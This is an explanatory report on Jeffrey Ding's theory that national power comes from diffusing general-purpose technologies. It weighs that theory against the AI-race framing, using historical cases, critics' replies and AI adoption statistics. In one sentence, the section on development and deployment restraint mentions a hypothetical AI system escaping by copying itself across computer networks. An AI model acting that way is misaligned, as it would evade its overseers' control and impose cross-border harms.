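# If national power comes from adopting AI widely: what follows for AI races and safety restraint

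## The argument, its steps and its vocabulary

Politicians and company heads often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China. The EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *AI race* defines a technology race more strictly, as one in which the first team to develop the technology gets all or most of its benefits. If AI works this way, a country that slows down to make its systems safe may lose most of those benefits to a country that does not.

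The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains lasting economic leadership by spreading certain technologies through its whole economy, and that inventing them first matters much less. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, describes the contrast as one between broad adoption across many sectors and dominance in a few "leading" industries. Ding's claim is the core of what this report calls the diffusion view. If reaching the best AI first is worth less than governments assume, they have less reason to hurry and can take more care over safety. Other writers have argued for this conclusion on partly separate grounds.

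### The terms

A *general-purpose technology* keeps improving after its invention, finds uses in most sectors of an economy and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It lit homes, drove factory machines and made the refrigerator and the computer possible. A new cancer drug is not a general-purpose technology, even if it is a great scientific feat, because almost nobody outside medicine has a use for it.

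*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a country's firms, public bodies and people. Its breadth is how many of them use the technology, and its intensity is how much of their work they do with it. For example, two countries have the same breadth of computer use among firms if nine in ten firms in each own a computer. But if firms in one country only type letters on it while firms in the other run their orders, stock and payroll on it, the second country has higher intensity.

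In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages, the last of which is diffusion: the invention of new methods, such as large language models; innovation, in which companies build products with those methods; adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use a product; and diffusion, the wider social process through which adoption rises. Their example is factory electrification. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

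The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. A *frontier lead* is how long one developer or country has its best system before a comparable one exists elsewhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives an example. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Measured by public release dates, the American lead in that one technique was four months.

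The *prize* of a race is what the winner gains over the loser. The largest prize anyone claims for AI is a *decisive advantage*, a lead big enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. An AI system that let one state disable every rival's arsenal, and then stop the rivals from rebuilding, would give that state a decisive advantage. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give the United States one. The monopoly ended after four years, as the technology executive Alvin Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

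*Race pressure* is the incentive to give up safety for speed because a rival may get ahead. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, expressed it when he ordered AI into various military systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it). *Restraint* means accepting slower development or deployment for the sake of safety, either alone or by agreement with others. For example, the self-driving car maker Waymo put its cars on the road more cautiously than its competitor Cruise.

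### The five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Lasting national power rests on productivity across the whole economy.
2. That productivity comes from the wide adoption of general-purpose technologies, more than from inventing them first.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. So the prize for reaching the frontier first is small or short-lived.
5. So racers have less reason to cut safety, and restraint costs them less.

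Ding defends the first three claims. Arbel and Tokson defend the last two, mostly by pointing to how quickly AI knowledge leaks from one developer to the next. Their argument hardly depends on Ding's history, so a reader can reject one set of claims and keep much of the other.

Step 1 depends on what one counts as power. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews with his reply, Ding endorses a measure by the political scientist Michael Beckley that captures both economic size and efficiency by multiplying a country's total output (GDP) by its output per head. David Kang, one of the reviewers, reasons that China has four times the American population and so needs only a quarter of American output per head to catch up. On Beckley's measure, a China with equal total output and a quarter of the output per head would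 score only a quarter of the American figure (1 × 0.25). Ding counts efficiency because a large population also absorbs resources, in welfare and domestic security, that a state cannot then project abroad. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether technological leadership is necessary but not sufficient for dominance, since not every country that adopts well becomes a dominant power. The evidence that bears on this step is the record of how great powers rose and fell, along with military cases in which a single weapon may have mattered more than a productive economy.

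Step 2 is Ding's historical theory, which he supports with comparisons between countries during past industrial revolutions and some cross-country statistics. He opposes what scholars call the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by monopolizing innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. Ding's mechanism is what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, institutes and degree courses that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply a technology, rather than a few brilliant inventors. Early monopolists might also be better at spreading what they invent, which would make it hard for such comparisons to separate the effects of invention and adoption. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility but think the case of Japan, which led in several new industries in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, partly answers it.

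Step 3 depends on whether AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, objects that nobody can identify such technologies in advance, so the theory explains the past but gives little help with the present. Ding replies that researchers have begun to find ways to do so. Sergio Petralia, for example, collects the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary and counts the technological classes they fall into; the more classes, the more general the technology. The other main evidence on this question is statistics on how many people and firms use AI, and how intensively.

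Another doubt is that AI might be more than a general-purpose technology. Electricity did not design better power stations, but AI systems may speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. If that feedback is strong enough, step 3 could be true and step 4 could still fail. Growth theory, the branch of economics that models how existing technology helps produce new technology, is the natural tool for studying this question.

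Step 4 contains two claims. The first is that the prize may be *small*, because few users need the best system. In an interview carried by Homeland Security Newswire as *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman raised the possibility that AI companies are building something like ever faster cars. A top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers (in AI, to people working on cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research) but makes no difference to everyone else. The second claim is that the prize may be *short-lived*, because rivals catch up. Arbel and Tokson list several ways this happens: researchers publish their methods, companies release models for anyone to build on, developers train models on the outputs of a competitor's model (distillation), and spies steal what others keep secret. Even a secretive release can help rivals by proving that an approach works;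 after o1, competitors knew where to put their effort.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A small lead could last a long time, and a brief one could still be valuable if its holder used it at the right moment. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage rests on factories and unwritten skills. They think AI knowledge spreads more easily. Measurements of the frontier lead bear on how long the prize lasts, while growth theory and military cases bear on how large it could become in the meantime.

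Step 5 concerns how the prize affects behavior. A racer who skips a safety test raises both its chance of winning and its chance of an accident, and the smaller the prize, the less reason it has to take that risk. Most formal models of races describe this tradeoff. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. The other evidence includes laboratory experiments in which people play racing games, government documents that show what states say they are competing for, and the record of what those who paused or adopted safety rules lost by doing so.

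### Who argues what

Arbel and Tokson draw the most direct conclusion for safety. They argue that the competition has no finish line and that leading it brings only modest, temporary gains, so they want American policymakers to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they would for prescription drugs or cars. Graylin agrees that a lasting lead is unlikely and adds that, once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades and cite Ding on how countries differ in their capacity to spread new technology.

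On the other side, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could decide a war. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a temporary American lead might become durable because AI systems will eventually help make better AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state's survival would be threatened if a rival alone had superintelligence, and they expected states to sabotage each other's projects to prevent this.

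How much someone thinks a country would gain by winning an AI race does not settle whether they favor restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the gain would be enormous, and for that reason they warn against an all-out American attempt to win. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is an ordinary technology, yet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* they set out the downsides of measures such as government restrictions on what companies may release, and prefer to make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. If the diffusion view is right, a country gives up less by showing restraint. Whether restraint is worthwhile even then depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

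### Whose prize, which restraint, real or believed

Discussions of the AI race often confuse what a country stands to gain with what a company stands to gain. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Google lost its lead, but the United States lost nothing because both companies are American. Conversely, a country whose factories and hospitals adopt a cheap foreign model may grow more productive while its own AI companies lose sales. Furman observes that the valuations and spending of the leading AI companies are consistent with an attempt to take most of a market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. So a company may have strong reasons to race even where its country has weak ones. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita,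 Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on how incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first.

Companies also have an interest in presenting the prize they compete for as a national one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an early example from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

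Restraint in developing AI also differs from restraint in deploying it. A company restrains development when it postpones training a more powerful model, and a hospital restrains deployment when it tests an existing model before using it for diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks come from deployment. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race into careless deployment, because the resulting accidents fall mainly on the careless country. They compare this to nuclear power, since states raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, whose accidents frighten the people who live near them. Their analysis leaves out military AI. It also applies less well to accidents that cross borders, such as the escape of a system that copies itself from one computer network to another. A *hazard externality* is the part of a risk that one racer's speed imposes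 on others and that the racer therefore ignores.

On the diffusion view, national power comes from adopting AI, and being first at the frontier brings little. A country would therefore lose much more by delaying adoption than by delaying frontier development. A government that accepted Ding's theory might worry less about who trains the best model and push AI into its ministries, schools and armed forces as fast as it could. That would be an *adoption race*, with safety risks of its own.

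In step 5, race pressure depends on how large leaders believe the prize is, while what a country loses through restraint depends on how large it actually is. Vice President JD Vance has worried that an American pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese AI, and a government that believes this will feel pressure to race even if the prize is small. Arbel and Tokson argue that the belief can also create the rivalry it describes. Each country sees the other's investment as aggression and invests more in response, and each round is then taken as further proof that the race is real. For the diffusion view to reduce race pressure, it has to be true, both governments have to believe it, and each needs some confidence that the other believes it too.

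## Historical comparisons: did nations rise by inventing first or by adopting widely?

Most of the historical evidence for the diffusion view comes from one research project. Ding (2021) set out the argument in a doctoral thesis at Oxford, published a version in *International Studies Quarterly* and expanded it into *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he arrived at the theory by studying past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI, and that the evidence from all of them pointed away from the standard account.

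That account is the leading-sector theory, in which the country that pioneers a new industry grows powerful from the monopoly profits it earns while its rivals are still learning. Wellisz, in a 2024 review for the IMF, names the historian Paul Kennedy among those who popularized it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's claim that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If he is right, being first matters a great deal, and history gives governments good reason to fear coming second in AI.

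### How the test works

Both theories predict that technologically strong countries will rise, so knowing which country rose often doesn't show which theory is right. Ding therefore compares how the country rose, looking for three observable differences in each industrial revolution.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the effect comes | Early, while the pioneer has few competitors | Late, often decades after the technology appears |
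| Where the advantage lies | In inventing first and keeping rivals out | In spreading the technology further and faster than rivals |
| How widely growth spreads | A few new industries account for most of it | Many industries share it |

If cotton spinning made Britain the leading economy, British growth should have jumped while only Britain had the best spinning machines, and most of that growth should have come from textiles. If the cause was mechanization in general, growth should have come later and appeared in every trade that bought iron machinery.

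The skill infrastructure that Ding credits for wider adoption changed a great deal over the three revolutions, from mechanics' institutes with night lectures to computer science degrees.

### The cases and the statistics

In the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1760 to 1840, Britain's key general-purpose technology was cheap iron rather than steam or cotton. Ding told The Wire China that cheap iron made early mechanization possible. France also produced many of the period's major breakthroughs, but Ding attributes Britain's edge to the average technical literacy of its machinists and mechanical engineers.

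Between about 1870 and 1914 Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. The United States still overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through the making of sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, and the land-grant universities that taught practical mechanical engineering across the country.

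Japan was expected to overtake the United States in the 1980s but never did. Its firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding recalls that Japan had narrowed its productivity gap with the United States from some 70 percent to about 5 percent, but Japan then stalled. Computers spread less widely there than in the United States, above all in services, which Ding blames on a centrally planned software curriculum and an immigration policy that kept foreign engineers out.

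The book adds a statistical test on a larger sample of countries, which Wei and Solingen describe in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues. The test relates the training of software engineers to computerization, so it bears on the theory's link from broad skills to broad adoption. The link from broad adoption to an advantage over rival powers still depends on the historical cases.

### What the design can show about being first

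Ding tests his hypothesis on only three cases, and he drew it from the same history. He reduces these problems by checking several predictions in each case, so a theory has to get the timing, the source of the advantage and the spread of growth all right. Japan is stronger evidence than the other two cases because the theories predict different outcomes there, as well as different paths.

A more serious limit is that Ding compares leadership in one set of industries with wide use of a different technology. He sets German chemicals against American machine tools, and Japanese electronics against American computerization. But Americans had also pioneered much of the computer industry, and contemporaries called manufacture with interchangeable parts the "American system". So the country that adopted a technology most widely was often also strong in inventing it. None of the three cases cleanly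 shows one power inventing a general-purpose technology well ahead of everyone and a rival overtaking it by adopting the technology more thoroughly, which would be the most useful precedent for a government worried about AI. Britain and France come closest, since France shared in the early inventions, but Britain was inventing too.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) grants that the ability to invent and the ability to adopt can be highly correlated. Whoever pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and foreigners struggle to absorb it without the unwritten know-how behind it. But he also cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. He cites a study, too, in which indicators of how widely information about new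 techniques circulated, including the number of books published on a technology, tracked later productivity better than research spending and patenting did.

Ding measures outcomes as a lasting lead in productivity over forty years or more. This can show that a temporary monopoly did not settle who led the world economy a generation later, but it would miss a two-year advantage that mattered enormously at the time, because such an advantage would hardly show in long-run productivity figures. People who fear losing an AI race are often worried about that kind of advantage.

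The history therefore supports a moderate claim better than the strong one Ding sometimes makes. In a Foreign Affairs essay excerpted in the Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he wrote that without diffusion "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter." His cases do suggest that leadership in new industries is not enough for lasting economic dominance, but they barely address whether a head start in the decisive technology is worth little.

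### Critics and replies

David Kang disputes the diffusion theory's most important case, Japan. He doubts that Japan, with a population he puts at about a third of the American one, could ever have overtaken the United States. He attributes its later stagnation to political complacency and an inward-looking culture, and by his figures its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. If Japan was bound to fall short anyway, its failure is not evidence for the diffusion theory.

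Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. Japan had about half the American population, its output per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output reached 71 percent. These two output figures must use different prices, because half the people producing 85 percent as much each would give a total of only about 43 percent. The strong yen probably explains much of the higher total. Kang therefore has the stronger argument about size.

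Ding's theory is about productivity, though, and population does not explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up. The rival explanation for that stall is bad economic policy. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), an interview published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part. Slow computerization remains a plausible cause, but one of several.

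Although Drezner earlier set out the leading-sector view, Ding persuades him that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he objects that Ding's theory leaves out politics. If decades pass between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity, countries settle their future rank long before anyone can see it, and elected leaders have little reason to care. Ding answers that scholarship can at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's pool of AI engineers. He also concedes that few people lobby hard for diffusion, because its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. For example, he says that under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, money for semiconductor plants flowed much faster than money for training scientists and engineers. A government could therefore accept Ding's whole theory and still add to race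 pressure by spending its money at the frontier, because the organized interests are there.

Wei and Solingen also object that Ding does not specify in advance which training institutions will work, so there is a danger of calling whatever the winner had "good skill infrastructure" after the fact. Ding admits the gap and suggests that decentralized education systems may adapt best. Wei and Solingen then ask when a leading power will let its technology spread abroad, as the United States did with China for decades. This question complicates the diffusion view because a country can only adopt technology it can get.

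### China's diffusion deficit

Victor Seow, the historian on the roundtable, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake and whose measures they use. The question applies to Ding's best-known claim about the present, which concerns the "diffusion deficit" of a country that is strong at producing new technology but weak at spreading it. Ding's precedent is the Soviet Union. By 1970 it had launched the first satellite and was spending a larger share of its output on research than any other country, but its planned economy could not get new techniques into ordinary firms.

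To measure China's deficit, Ding used the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. He counted the quality of a country's top three universities and the research budgets of its top three firms as measures of innovation capacity, and links between businesses and universities as a measure of diffusion capacity. He then averaged each country's world rankings for each capacity, so a lower number is better.

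| Average world ranking | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China and the United States rank nearly level on innovation, but China trails by about twenty places on diffusion. Both countries rank worse on diffusion than on innovation, though the gap is larger for China (33 places) than for the United States (15).

Other figures in the testimony support the same conclusion. American firms used cloud computing at more than double the Chinese rate in 2018. As a rough measure of how many places could train a competent AI engineer, Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI conference. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He published the full argument in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024). In the ChinaFile interview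 *U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, he used it to challenge an Australian think tank's finding that China led in 37 of 44 technologies. The think tank had judged all of them on innovation.

The measure is crude. Sorting the indicators into groups takes judgment, and an average of rankings doesn't show how large the differences between countries are. Small rich countries can also push China down the list without being its rivals. The indicators cover older digital technology rather than AI, and China has spread some technologies very fast, including mobile payments and high-speed rail. Kang cites a figure from Ding's own book, that productivity gains accounted for 78 percent of Chinese growth from 1978 to 2007, which is hard to reconcile with China being bad at absorbing technology. Ding can answer that China started far behind and has not caught up. Its economy is about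 65 percent the size of the American one, and its productivity lags by more.

The host of Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology* asked Ding whether China's new enthusiasm for open-source AI might be closing its diffusion deficit, and how he would revise the China chapter for a second edition. If China does close the deficit, Ding's forecast of American success would be wrong, but his diffusion theory would still hold.

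### Ding on the AI race and on safety

In Senate testimony in September 2023, Ding advised the committee to "keep calm", said the American lead in AI should endure, and rejected the claim that domestic regulation would let China race ahead, as he had in an essay with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. He based this reassurance partly on China's diffusion deficit and partly on an estimate that Chinese language models trailed by years. That estimate became outdated, as the four-month gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggests. By December 2024, he told The New Bazaar that China was getting close to the United States on many measures of AI innovation.

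Ding describes the AI race as a marathon to adopt the technology across the whole economy, and he expects the United States to win it. His theory would offer little comfort to someone who accepts it but expects their own country to lose. He also worries that if American export controls stalled the Chinese economy, a frustrated China might become more aggressive, and he thinks a weak China could threaten American security more than a stable one.

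He argues that a government that mistakes the competition for a contest to monopolize breakthroughs will neglect other risks, including accidents with powerful AI systems, and that managing those may require cooperation with the rival. He also argues in the ChinaTalk interview that sensible regulation can help a technology spread. Accidents set back the adoption of nuclear energy and could do the same to AI. On this view, restraint partly serves diffusion, so a country that wants wide adoption gives up even less by exercising it.

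His testimony contains a caveat that people who cite him against racing should include. His analysis concerns economic growth, and he allows that it may be right to focus on who innovates first when the subject is military power, prestige or control of supply chains. Even on military power, he adds that an armed force that fields a new system early may be slow to equip all its units with it.

### What must hold for AI

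The pattern applies to AI only if AI is a general-purpose technology, and early signs suggest that it is. Ding cites a study of job postings in which machine learning looked more general than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. He also notes that patents citing machine learning come from a wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology. Still, people have guessed wrong before, as when an American official in 2003 described the potential of nanotechnology as nearly "biblical".

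For the historical pattern to hold for AI, adoption must also stay slow and depend on many ordinary skilled people. Teddy Collins, who had worked at the AI company DeepMind and in the White House, pointed out to Ding in the ChinaTalk interview that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a few experts at a few companies might bring AI to nearly everyone. Ding conceded that his expectation that adoption would take several decades might be "a bit outdated" for software, but added that scholars have so far found only slightly shorter diffusion times. Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that AI replaces workers and so drives its own spread. A country would then need fewer trained engineers to adopt it, and a lead at the frontier could become an economic lead much sooner.

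A follower can compete by adopting AI only if knowledge also keeps crossing borders. Ding expects that no country will be able to keep AI to itself. If the leader could withhold its best models and the chips that run them, the follower would be spreading an inferior product, and the gap might widen over time.

The hardest condition is that AI's benefits come mainly through wide use. The critics Ding meets most often in Washington reject it because they expect recursive self-improvement to give one country the equivalent of a hundred million programmers, able to carry out cyberattacks and win a military advantage. Ding answers that people will still have to monitor and deploy such systems and reorganize their work around them, though he admits that everyone in this debate is guessing. His answer fits hospitals and small manufacturers well, but it fits cyberattacks less well, because a government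 could launch one from a few data centers before most of its firms had adopted AI.

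## Adoption statistics: is AI spreading as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies?

Ding's history applies to AI only if AI spreads slowly. If firms need decades to work AI into their operations, a country that reaches the frontier six months late loses little, because most of its firms wouldn't have used the newest model in those six months. If AI spreads through an economy in two or three years, a short lead at the frontier could become an economic lead. Adoption statistics can help decide between these possibilities, but the term "adoption" covers everything from asking a chatbot for a recipe to rebuilding a warehouse around automated planning.

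### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than old ones. The 45-year average is weak evidence of how long AI will take to spread within the United States, because it includes many poor countries and measures the wait until a technology arrives in a country, which may come long before most people there use it.

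*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, distinguishes the adoption lag, which is how late a technology arrives in a country, from the intensity of adoption, which is how much the country uses it in the long run. For example, two countries that both got telephones in 1890 have the same lag, but if one ends up with a telephone in every house and the other with one in every village, their intensity differs. The same line of research attributes much of the divergence in incomes between countries to differences in lags in the nineteenth century and to differences in intensity in the twentieth.

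In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that once intensity is counted, technologies do not spread along the usual S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. They also find that gaps in adoption between countries closed by about 4 percent a year for a typical technology, a rate that would halve a gap in about 17 years. Countries converged three times faster on technologies developed since 1925 than on older ones.

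AI has reached countries faster than the technologies in these studies did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and three years later researchers at Microsoft estimated AI use in 147 economies. If AI is still spreading slowly, the delay must be in how much people use it.

Even heavy use may not show up as higher productivity for years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It moves ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around a new machine. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are creating a better way of working, but the statistics do not count that as output. When the redesign is finished and the 100 workers make 130 units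 a day, the statistics overstate the gain, because they leave out the year of work that went into it.

The J-curve explains why factory electrification took so long to show in productivity figures, but it also makes weak figures easy to excuse. Productivity can be weak at first whether a technology will transform the economy or disappoint, so weak figures alone cannot show whether AI's believers or its skeptics are right.

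### How many American firms use AI

About every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms using it rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", which also counts firms that use AI only for tasks like marketing or tax records, and the share was 17.3 percent. A chart joining the two series would show a jump within two months that came mostly from the new question.

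Growth looks steady under the new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, but reached 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. Over those months, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows a similar pattern for August 2026, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest using AI.

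Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates how much of the economy it has reached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The second number is more useful for judging national productivity, but it doesn't mean that 32 percent of workers used AI, because it includes all 10,000 employees of a company even if only the legal department uses it.

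The firms in that paper expected the share using AI to reach 22 percent within six months. Such forecasts can be informative. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that around 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. These expectations don't suggest a sudden takeoff among ordinary firms.

Surveys of big companies give much higher figures. A 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function, when the Census figure was no higher than 10 percent. McKinsey surveys many large companies, whereas most American firms are small, and it counted use in any function. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, measures a more demanding kind of use. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling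 up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise with it.

### Microsoft's country rankings

The most cited figures for comparing countries come from Microsoft, which sells AI products and so has an interest in wide adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code, in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4 percent in Singapore. The United States ranked 21st with 31.3 percent. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* reports that the American share rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter, but the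 country still ranked 21st.

These are estimates rather than counts. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method, which multiplies three quantities:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a PC or tablet) × (adjustment for mobile phones)

The first comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data, which Microsoft checks for visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The second comes from counts of Windows devices, scaled up by Windows' share of the market. For the third, Misra and colleagues assume that people split their AI use between phone and computer as they split their internet use in general. To avoid counting anyone twice, they then subtract the people they expect to use AI on both. If 20 percent of people use AI on a computer and 15 percent on a phone, they expect 3 percent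 (0.20 × 0.15) to do both and arrive at 32 percent. They concede that this probably overstates the total, since people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on the other.

Another adjustment affects the ranking. Where few Windows users share their data, as in parts of Europe, the method mixes a country's own figure with the world average. A country with half the usual rate of sharing gets half its figure from the world average, which lowers the figure if adoption there is high. The Windows data also covers Apple devices only partly, as The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* points out. If Mac owners use AI more than Windows owners do, the figure for the United States is too low. A difference of a few places therefore means little, but a gap as large as that between the Emirates and the United States probably reflects a real difference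 in adoption.

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* presents the contrast between American innovation and American adoption as the main puzzle. The company's report on Britain concluded that "frontier capability does not automatically produce broad diffusion" and advised Britain not to concentrate on matching American and Chinese spending on models. This is nearly Ding's position. The figures support part of it, since the country with the strongest AI developers isn't the one where the largest share of people use AI.

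Adoption statistics don't show that wide use of AI brings national power. Few people expect the United Arab Emirates to overtake the United States because a larger share of its people use chatbots. Misra and colleagues find that AI use closely follows income per head, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly). Adoption could produce such a correlation by making countries rich, but AI products are too new to have done that, so rich countries must be adopting more.

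The Chinese figure, 16.4 percent, is about half the American one and fits Ding's claim that China has a diffusion deficit. But Microsoft has little data on China. Microsoft's next report will count more AI services, which should raise the Chinese figure in particular, according to *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* in the Finnish magazine ETN.

### Why consumer use runs ahead of productive use

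A person can start using a chatbot in a minute. A hospital that wants AI to handle its billing has to connect the system to patient records, satisfy its lawyers, decide who checks the results and change the jobs of its billing staff. So the number of users can grow quickly while the way organizations work changes slowly.

Much of the personal use also has little to do with output. ETN reports that people in developed economies especially use AI to look for information, plan purchases and ask for advice. These uses have value, but they hardly appear in productivity statistics. Use at work can be limited too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The survey is old, and hours of use have surely risen, but it shows that many people can use AI without using it for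 much of their work.

Company purchases overstate use in a similar way. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) describes companies using AI agents in their core operations and reports that daily users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew more than fivefold. Yet Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, told investors that adoption remains early in core processes such as supply chains and merchandising, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft's Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*. He also said that a model trained on Alaska Airlines' repair codes gave the airline better results at lower cost than frontier models. Microsoft has an interest in this claim because it sells such models, but if the example is typical, many firms don't need frontier models for their most valuable uses.

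### What happened in software

Software is the best place to look for gains from AI because programmers adopted it early, their work is entirely digital, and public records show each stage of what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what each did next.

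The study covers three generations of tools. The first was autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. Next came agents that write code alongside the programmer, and then agents that work on a task alone. The last column adds the effects of all three.

| Increase after adopting | Autocomplete | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes to code) | 36% | 180% |
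| Projects worked on | | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 10% | 30% |

Developers wrote far more code but finished only somewhat more software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share of them attracted almost no users.

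Demirer and colleagues favor the explanation that human work is a bottleneck, because people still have to review the code, decide what to build and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes.

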